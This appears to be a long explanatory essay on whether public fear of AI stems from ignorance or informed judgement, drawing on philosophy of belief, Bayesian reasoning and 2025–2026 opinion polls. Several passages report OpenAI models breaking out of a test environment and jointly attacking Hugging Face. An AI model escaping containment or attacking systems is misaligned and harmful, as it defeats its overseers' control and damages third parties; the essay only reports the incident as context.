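# Public fear of AI and the weight of expert opinion

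## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

People now argue about public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) as well as about what the technology will do. Some politicians and business leaders hold that people fear AI because they do not understand it, or because they rely on alarming stories instead. Campaigners and a number of AI researchers reply that many of the people who understand AI best are frightened too. A layperson, meaning anyone without specialist knowledge of the question at issue, has to decide how much weight to give the warnings, the reassurances and their own unease.

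Both claims made headlines in September 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had reported that some of its AI models broke out of a supposedly secure test environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. Calls for a slowdown followed, some of them from the heads of AI companies. President Donald Trump rejected them on 14 September. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the risks a "hoax" and attributed efforts to limit the technology to a conspiracy. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has offered a milder and more fully explained version of this view. TechSpot, in *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, quoted him in January blaming "very well-respected people" for spreading a "science fiction narrative". In September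 he told CBS News, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), that predictions of human extinction within a few years were irresponsible and had no basis in science. Neither man called the public ignorant in these remarks, but both attributed the fear to what people had heard from others rather than to anything AI had done, which is close to the ignorance claim.

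Two days after Trump's post, Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Hinton is a computer scientist and Nobel laureate whom the press often calls the "godfather of AI". He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of a technology he had helped to create (Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). Asked how long lawmakers had to set up safeguards, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He added that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. Senator Bernie Sanders has said, in remarks carried by Common Dreams, that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future.

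### What causes a belief and what supports it

These two claims answer different questions and can both be true, though people use them against each other. The ignorance claim concerns the cause of a belief, in this case how the public came to be afraid, while the expert claim concerns its support, or whether there are good reasons to be afraid. Most people might have picked up their fear from films even if Hinton's reasons are excellent. Or the public might have good reasons to worry, and Hinton might be mistaken about how little time is left.

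Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* illustrates the difference with two jurors who hear the same strong evidence of a man's guilt. One is convinced by the evidence, the other by the man's suspicious appearance. Both are right and have good reasons available, but only the juror who used the evidence knows that the man is guilty. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason a person holds it the basing relation.

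The same split can exist among people who fear AI. One woman fears it because of a film she saw when she was twelve. Her neighbour fears it because he read about the attack on Hugging Face and reasoned that engineers who cannot contain a system during a test may fail to contain a stronger one later. A pollster who asks whether they are worried will record the same answer for both.

A person also does not have to be able to state her reasons. Hardly anyone remembers how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet it seems obvious that they are right to go on believing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, though philosophers argue about why. Informed judgement here means believing something for relevant reasons, which can include trust in a well-chosen source, and being ready to drop the belief if those reasons fail. A layperson can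 have it without being able to explain how a chatbot works.

What causes a belief can differ from what supports it, so the origin of a belief cannot settle whether it is true. The woman who saw the film may still be right. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if this is correct, anyone who wants to reject Marx's account of alienation still has to find a fault in the reasons he gave for it. Skipping that step commits the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it.

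There is one kind of case in which origins do matter. If someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, and then realises what she has done, she ought to give the belief up, because the coin would have landed as it did whatever the facts were. Kahane calls a process like that "off track", and he sets out what philosophers call a debunking argument in two premises:

- Causal premise: some process X explains why the person believes p.
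- Epistemic premise: X is off track, so it would not lead her to the truth about p.

So her belief in p is unjustified. A fear can fail this test as easily as any other belief. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, a paper on how people react to debunking arguments, gives the example of someone who believes sunlight is extremely dangerous and then learns that she has caught a virus that makes people believe this.

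Kahane holds that an off-track cause discredits a belief in this way only if it leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. The ignorance claim therefore needs more than evidence that films and headlines play some part in public fear. Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, but his belief in relativity is no less justified for that. People also sometimes acquire a belief for a bad reason and keep it for good reasons they find later.

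Whether media coverage of AI meets that strict condition is an empirical question. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column at TechCentral.ie, cites 1999 work by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics. According to the column, Gaskell found that the amount of media coverage predicted public fear, and the size of the underlying risk did not. If that held for AI, the number of frightened people would be no evidence of danger, since just as many would be frightened if there were no danger. But real events can prompt coverage. Newspapers wrote about Hugging Face because the attack took place, so a worry that began with those reports can be traced to a real event.

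The cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. In White's (2010) example from *You just believe that because*, he believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory both explains his belief and supports it. Silva (2016) points out that learning where a belief came from can even strengthen it, as when a person discovers that the fact she believes caused her to believe it. The Hugging Face attack gives this kind of support to the belief that AI companies can lose control of their systems during tests, but much weaker support to the belief that AI will destroy humanity.

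A successful debunking argument removes a reason for believing something but gives no reason to believe the opposite, and Kahane notes that it can undermine both sides of a dispute. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) takes its headline from Huang's remark about AI leaders who press for a slowdown. TechSpot found Huang's own view unsurprising because his company's hardware powers the industry. If both suspicions are correct, the public has less reason to trust either side, but the danger itself is unchanged.

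### Four things that people call fear

The word "fear" covers four different things. An emotion is a state, such as dread, that people feel in the body. A stated concern is an answer to a question, usually one asked by a pollster. A probability estimate is a number for how likely an outcome is. A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do.

A person's fear, estimate of the danger and view on policy need not match. A nervous passenger might grip the armrest while knowing that the plane will almost certainly land. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years if governments do not regulate it strongly. He therefore thinks survival is much more likely, but he still wants a slowdown because a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone is a large risk. Somebody else could accept his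 number and still oppose a slowdown for a reason Trump gives in NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*, that the United States must not lose a technological race with China.

A King's College London survey of the British public showed some of these differences. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported that 41% said they were afraid of AI, about seven in ten were worried about its economic impact, and two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. So at least roughly three in ten people were worried about the economic impact but didn't say they were afraid. None of these figures is a probability estimate, and the 41% is based on people's own reports of fear, which pollsters can't observe. The seven in ten were worried about the economy, which doesn't mean they expected a catastrophe such as human extinction.

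The charge of ignorance applies better to probability estimates than to policy preferences. Better information could correct an estimate that is far too high or too low. It is less likely to change a policy preference, because two people who agree on every estimate may still disagree about which risks are worth taking.

### Doubt in both directions

Lay scepticism, meaning laypeople's doubt about what experts say of AI, does not belong to either camp. Some people doubt the warnings. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, tried to explain Trump's word "hoax" to reporters by saying that everyone had seen this movie before. Johnson said that somebody creates a catastrophe, the media and social media get worked up, and everybody says we will all be dead in ten years.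 The columnist at TechCentral.ie recalls older scares, including 1940s newspaper warnings that the electronic computer was a monster and the fear of "grey goo", tiny self-replicating machines that would consume all life. But the columnist concedes that the loudest alarms now come from AI's own creators, and that this is new.

Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, objects instead that the statement that AI might soon kill everyone is vague and unfalsifiable. He grants that people with credentials believe it, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. Lemire himself specializes in software performance, and a specialist in one subject can be a layperson in another, so it is not obvious whether his doubts count as expert or lay opinion.

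Other people doubt the reassurances. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told the public not to trust the AI industry to regulate itself, and not to trust much else that its billionaires say. But Greer does want people to take those billionaires seriously when they say the technology they are building is dangerous. Johnson distrusts those who raise the alarm, while Greer distrusts those who promise to manage the danger themselves, so calling someone "sceptical about AI" explains very little without saying what they doubt.

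### The vocabulary of forecasts

Experts tend to state their disagreements as dates and probabilities. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each survey defines it differently, and a less demanding definition brings the expected date forward. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. According to NDTV Profit, Hinton said that timelines for superintelligence used to be thirty or fifty years and that many researchers now say only a few.

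Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People who work on AI safety also use the half-joking term "p(doom)" for an estimate of the chance that AI wipes humanity out. Risk and timeline are separate because AGI could arrive soon and do no lasting harm, or arrive late and be fatal. Johnson's assurance that people will not all be dead in ten years combines the two. A person could agree with him and still accept Hinton's 10% estimate, because it covers thirty years. Many estimates are also conditional. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, puts the chance of a catastrophe from AGI at 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

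Researchers often summarize many people's estimates with the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If five experts answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5%, while the mean, or ordinary average, is 21.2%. The median would still be 5% if the highest answer were 11% instead of 90%. It is therefore stable when a few answers are extreme, but it shows little about how far apart the experts are.

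A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For working out how far evidence should move a credence, odds are more convenient: a credence of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, one chance for against nine against. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A standard result in probability theory, Bayes' theorem, then gives a simple rule:

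new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader has a credence of 10% that a certain AI system is unsafe, and an engineer who has examined the system warns against it. The reader thinks such an engineer would give a warning 60% of the time if the system were unsafe and 20% of the time if it were safe, so the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a credence of 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such systems, the engineer would warn against 6 of the 10 unsafe ones and 18 of the 90 safe ones, so 6 of the 24 warnings, or 25%, would be about unsafe systems. After the warning, the reader should consider the danger two and a half times as likely as before, but still think the system is probably safe.

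The same rule applies to reassurance. If the engineer examines the system and gives no warning, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and the odds fall to 1 to 18, a credence of about 5%. An engineer who warns against every system has a ratio of 1, so the reader's credence stays at 10%. This is an example of Kahane's off-track process, because the engineer would have given the warning whether or not the system was safe.

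According to Hong, Huang gives AI doomsday "a 0% chance". Taken literally, that is a credence of zero, which no warning or accident could ever raise, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Huang may well have meant only that the chance is tiny. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a credence as small as one in a thousand to about even odds.

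## What the public fears and whether the fears are reasoned

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than five years ago. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organization, has asked six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. In that survey, only 9% were more excited.

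Nearly all of the rise happened within eight months, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by early August 2023. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), but that can't explain the jump, because the present wording was already in use in December 2022. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, while the overall figure hardly changed.

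Pollsters turned to asking about catastrophe in the autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac also asked which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing so. More chose people (52%) than agents (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking from a separate September poll.

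Two more polls followed in October. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of each danger: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction.

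The British are uneasy too. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), King's College London's report on an April survey of 2,000 UK adults, found that 41% said they were afraid of AI. Only 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. Even so, 43% expected to use AI in the future and 26% did not. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier surveys, found that people in China and India were often more optimistic than people in the United States and Britain. Much the same technology is available in all four countries, so part of the difference probably comes from what people expect their employers and governments to do with it.

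### Why 73% and 33% do not conflict

Quinnipiac's 73% and ABC's 33%, from polls taken within weeks of each other, are answers to different questions, so the gap between them isn't evidence of a contradiction or a collapse in public fear. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that something could happen, while ABC asked how high the risk was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can consistently tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell ABC that the risk isn't high. Most people would be concerned about a 5% chance of their house burning down this year, even though few would say it will probably happen.

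Other pollsters have worded the question differently. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,064 American adults that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk* covers an early example, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,440 adults.

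| Poll | Date | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | Does AI pose risks to humanity's future? | 61% yes, 22% no | i24NEWS |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely | Jain |
| Politico | September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
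| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | How high is the risk of human extinction from AI? | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |

The 2026 polls agree more closely than their headlines suggest. The strongest answers alone account for 27%, 37%, 38% and 33% of respondents. Including "moderate" or "somewhat" answers raises Politico's figure to 63% and Quinnipiac's to 73%. So perhaps a third of Americans think the danger is large, and about another third are worried but don't think it is that large. Hinton's estimate was 10%, so it doesn't support the view of the 17% who told Politico that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

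Offering a middle answer also changes the results. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, which left almost nobody undecided. Three weeks earlier, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought the impact was positive, and the other half weren't sure or didn't answer. Many of the people who told ABC that AI was bad would probably have told Reuters that they weren't sure.

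Few of these questions measure fear as an emotion. In a database of 189 public opinion studies, Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe and 4% were about what they feel.

### What people bring up themselves

All the figures on extinction come from questions that mentioned it, and people who have never thought about a danger may still call it likely when a pollster describes it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

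Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Many voters may also have been considering the question for the first time and found "likely" an easy answer, in which case the 27% overstates settled belief. Some may see no point in voting on AI, since 49% in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle it. Respondents could also name only two issues, so a worried voter might have put AI third. The 6% therefore measures political priority and is a poor guide to how many people are worried.

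People's unprompted answers about AI give some evidence, though not much, against the suspicion that they got their fear from films. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. The evidence is limited because a person can think of ChatGPT first and still have learned from a film to fear AI.

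When asked open-ended questions about AI's effects, people often describe ordinary harms. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* found that respondents often worried about deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or sound), disinformation and people losing the ability to think for themselves. One man said he already couldn't believe most of what he saw on the internet and expected it to get worse.

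Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, had both kinds of fear, though a pollster would record him only as concerned. His main worry was losing his job, and he described self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it.

### Four tests for informed judgement

Four questions can help determine whether someone's fear of AI is an informed judgement, though no poll can show this directly. Is the person afraid of something specific? Does she think some harms are more likely than others, and is she roughly right about which? Does her fear change when events give her reason to? Can she explain why she is afraid?

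Many polls don't reveal what people are afraid of. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical", words that could describe a reaction to almost anything. Polls that list dangers have the opposite problem, because the pollster chooses the dangers. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, came closer to identifying people's fears by giving 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, most of them based on reported incidents. In one, the owner of a dog with diarrhoea asks Waso for help, and it recommends putting the dog down. In another, someone looking for a fun place to visit receives a real person's name, email address and phone number.

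The participants named a wide range of specific risks, though they only partly understood the causes. They generally knew about failures that users can see, such as invented facts, but often missed problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect their data. The study recruited participants online and asked about everyday uses of chatbots, so it is weaker evidence about fears of extinction.

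People rate some AI harms as more likely than others. In the ABC poll, the share who saw a high risk of hacking was 40 percentage points higher than the share who saw a high risk of extinction. If the same people rated both, at least 40% of them must have rated the two differently, which someone with a vague dread of everything about AI would not do. The order is also sensible, since AI agents had carried out a real attack in July and extinction has no comparable precedent. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar spread from a Fox News poll in April. Voters who thought AI hurt privacy outnumbered those who thought it helped by 50 points, but on people's daily lives the gap was only 5.

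British workers also distinguish the general danger from the danger to themselves. King's College London found that 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, yet 55% of workers weren't worried about their own jobs. The two beliefs are compatible, because unemployment can be widespread while most people stay in work. Graduates were more worried about their own roles than non-graduates (45% against 34%), which fits predictions that AI will affect office work first. In the same survey, 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own, so some respondents are probably underestimating its effect on themselves.

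A sensible order does not show that people's estimates are right or that they worked them out, since they may have picked up the order from headlines. Views also differ by party. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious. Extinction would kill members of both parties, so the gap must come from something other than the danger itself, perhaps trust in different sources or loyalty to politicians who have taken sides.

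The evidence that fear responds to events is mixed. Pew's big jump came just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when millions of people could try a capable system for the first time. But 2023 was also a year of alarming headlines, and a poll cannot separate the effect of an event from that of its coverage. General opinion barely moved during the far more dramatic summer of 2026. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). In September, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, 53% said so. About two-thirds of Americans told Pew in February that AI was advancing too fast, and 64% told the Associated Press the same in October. Reuters/Ipsos did record a rise from 36% in August to 39% in September in the share who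 thought AI was having a negative impact on society, but a three-point change between polls of this size can easily happen by chance.

Those flat lines can be explained without assuming that the public's fear has little to do with evidence. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about whether companies can control their systems, and it bears only slightly on whether AI will harm people in their daily lives. A fair test would be to ask the public the same question about control before and after July. People who already expected such accidents would also have little reason to change their answers when one happened.

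Whether people can give reasons for their fears is the hardest thing to judge from polls, because most pollsters don't ask. When they do, the answers can be concrete. People who opposed data centres near their homes told Quinnipiac in March that they were worried about electricity costs, water use and noise. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare assignments, told the Associated Press that she worried about its effects on children and about privacy. But people who give no reason may still have one, and a good reason may not be what caused the fear.

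### Dread, unfamiliarity and control

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades studying why people fear some hazards far more than their death tolls would suggest. He and his colleagues, including Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and motor vehicles on several scales, including how risky each hazard was, how much they dreaded it and how much control exposed people had. They then looked for patterns in the ratings, a method they called psychometric.

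In *Perception of Risk* (Science, 1987), Slovic reported that most of the scales reduced to two factors. "Dread risk" combines dread with lack of control, deadly consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" is higher for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. Laypeople's risk ratings depended heavily on dread, while experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

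An AI system that had escaped human control would score high on nearly everything in both lists, so Slovic's work predicts that people will be very afraid of it, whatever its actual probability. That could be a reason to discount the fear. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people tend to think about how bad it would be and hardly at all about how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "probability neglect". Some of the people who told ABC that the risk of extinction was high may have meant only that extinction would be terrible. Vividness can also distort people's estimates of risk. Slovic's group found that people tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and to underestimate deaths from quiet ones such as diabetes.

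Slovic thought that public attitudes contained wisdom as well as error. When his group asked laypeople only how many people a technology killed in a year, their answers roughly resembled the technical estimates, but they still called nuclear power very risky. They seem to have meant more by "risk" than a count of deaths. Control matters to people because a driver has chosen to get into the car, while a family downwind of a reactor may have had no say. Novelty matters because a low estimate for a new technology rests on little experience and is more likely to be wrong. A count of past deaths can't help people judge the risk of human extinction, because it would be zero whether the danger was tiny or enormous.

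One way to choose between these readings is to ask whether dread changes how likely people think a catastrophe is or how bad they think it would be. Suppose a man would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% if he thought about it calmly. If dread makes him say 20%, it has given him a false belief. If he sticks to 2% but wants stricter rules than he would want for a 2% chance of a stock market crash, he has made a judgement about what matters, which he can hold without being wrong about any fact about AI. A question about "high risk" mixes the two, so a pollster would have to ask separately how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be.

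Dread of the new and uncontrollable also doesn't seem to fully explain what people say. If it did, we might expect them to fear autonomous agents more than human criminals or governments, since people have long experience of one another. Quinnipiac and CBS both found the opposite.

### Distrust of the companies

Many people distrust those who build AI, and this may be one of their better reasons for worrying about it. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Just 3% trusted them a lot. In a CBS News (2026) poll earlier in the year, 78% said these companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 78% said they were doing so to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% must have believed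 they wanted both power and useful discoveries. Public opinion of the companies therefore seems mixed rather than uniformly hostile.

A layperson who can't judge whether a bridge is sound can still worry on learning that the builder skipped the inspections. How dangerous AI turns out to be will depend partly on how carefully companies test and release it, so evidence of carelessness is relevant even to people who don't know how the systems work. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. If people believe that company leaders would call their products safe whether or not they were, reassurance from those leaders is no evidence of safety and should leave their fear unchanged.

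Distrust supports some fears better than others. Someone who thinks that executives want power and lower wage bills has a reason to expect job cuts, and perhaps concealed accidents. Expecting extinction requires several more assumptions, since greedy people can build machines that work as intended. Some of the loudest warnings in September also came from the same company leaders, so a person who believes nothing they say should discount those warnings too, unless she thinks people are more believable when they speak against their own interests. A poll that measures trust and fear separately does not establish that one caused the other, and some people may distrust the companies because AI already frightens them.

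People who don't trust the companies want someone else to check their work. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The government is the most obvious candidate to check them, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who felt this way rose by 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, so both groups may have been judging the people in charge more than the government's technical ability.

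## Whether people who know more about AI fear it less

People who blame the fear of AI on ignorance seldom set out their reasoning in full. It seems to go like this:

1. The public knows little about AI.
2. People who know more about AI fear it less.
3. They fear it less because they know more.

So the public's fear is mostly a product of ignorance, and nobody should give it much weight.

This is the argument from ignorance. Logicians also use that name for an unrelated mistake, treating the lack of proof against a claim as proof of it. The argument here is a debunking argument in Kahane's sense, since it tries to discredit a belief by explaining where the belief came from. Premises 2 and 3 come from an older idea that researchers on public attitudes to science call the deficit model, according to which people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it, and teaching them reduces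 their opposition. A government that accepted this might respond to public fear of AI with classes rather than regulation.

### Three kinds of knowledge

A person can know how AI systems work, what they can now do, or the arguments about their dangers, and can know any one of these without the others. A retired programmer may understand how engineers train a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) but not have tried one since 2023. A teenager may use the latest version every day without knowing how it works. A philosophy student may know the arguments about extinction well but be unable to write code.

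These kinds of knowledge could affect fear differently. Someone who learns that a chatbot produces its answers by predicting text may stop imagining that it resents her. Someone who learns that AI agents attacked Hugging Face may become more worried. Learning the arguments about extinction could raise or lower her fear, depending on how good they are and whether she also hears the replies. So premise 2 could be true for one kind of knowledge and false for another.

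Premise 1 is probably true for knowledge of how AI works. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports the results of a 25-question multiple-choice test given to 1,006 people who resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and region. The median score was 13, and some of the correct answers were probably guesses. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) concludes from earlier surveys that most Americans have heard at least a little about AI but don't know many of its specific uses. It is harder to say how well the public knows the arguments about AI catastrophe, and some AI researchers know little about them.

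Ignorance of how AI works also matters less for some fears than for others. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who worried about losing his job, needs to know only that trucks can drive themselves, not how they do it.

### The deficit model's record

Researchers have tested the deficit model on other subjects for decades and found little support for it as a general rule. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was only about 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in attitude that knowledge accounted for, which was less than 1%. The link also varied more between fields of science than between countries, so a result about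 one technology is a poor guide to another.

Climate change fits the model less well. Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). On average, people who knew more science were slightly less worried about climate change. Most climate scientists are worried, so if ignorance were the obstacle, these people should have been more worried. The relationship also depended on people's values. Concern rose a little with scientific knowledge and skill with numbers among those who favoured equality and community, but fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. The two groups' levels of concern differed most among their most knowledgeable members. Kahan's explanation is that people use their abilities to defend what their group believes.

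The same could happen with AI if it becomes a partisan issue. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports on an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by the website Clearer Thinking, which found that political views had no significant effect on overall concern. A year later, the ABC poll found a 16-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who saw a high risk of extinction. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't prove that a partisan split has developed. But if one has, Kahan's work suggests that teaching both parties more about AI could widen it.

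The best evidence for blaming fear of a technology on ignorance comes from genetically modified food. For *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked more than 2,000 American and European adults how well they understood the subject, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed modified food, the worse they scored and the better they thought they understood the subject. The researchers found the same pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change.

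If people who fear AI overrate their knowledge of it, as Fernbach found with strong opponents of genetically modified food, a survey that relies on self-ratings will make them look well informed. Scientists broadly agree that the modified foods on sale are safe to eat, so Fernbach could treat strong opposition as a probable mistake. But experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, so there is no settled answer against which to judge the public's fear.

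### What the AI studies measured

Most studies find somewhat less fear among people who know more about AI or use it more. Palm and colleagues cite German research by Said and colleagues (2024) in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, surveyed students at 11 universities in Sichuan, China. Satmaz and Adıyaman (2026), in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, gave similar questionnaires to trainee teachers in Türkiye. Chapman University asks Americans every year what they fear, and Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* compares the answers of weekly AI users with those of people who never use it.

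| Source | People | Knowledge or use | Fear | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | 403 Americans, October 2025 | Self-rated knowledge | Average concern about 16 dangers | None found |
| Tully and colleagues | 1,000 people online | Score on a 17-question test | Fear of AI's impact on humanity | Correlation of about −0.11 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,482 nursing students, 2025 | Self-rated literacy | AI anxiety | Correlation of −0.43 |
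| Satmaz and Adıyaman | 335 trainee teachers, May 2026 | Self-rated literacy | AI anxiety | −0.17, allowing for earlier AI training |
| Gazzetta | 1,221 Americans, April 2026 | How often they use AI | Fear that AI will harm the political process | 46% of weekly users, 55% of people who never use it |

The nursing students show the strongest link by far, but their anxiety scores are a poor measure of how much they fear a catastrophe. The scale adds up 21 answers on four subjects: learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, "sociotechnical blindness" (worries that AI will malfunction, get out of control or fall into the wrong hands) and "AI configuration" (unease about humanlike machines). A student who dreads learning new software will score higher even if she has never thought about extinction.

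The literacy score has a similar weakness. Zeng and colleagues asked students how far they agreed with 12 statements about their own awareness, use and evaluation of AI and about its ethics, rather than testing what they knew. A confident student tends to rate her literacy high and her anxiety about learning low, whatever she knows. Literacy scores correlated more strongly with students' confidence in using AI (0.51) than with their anxiety.

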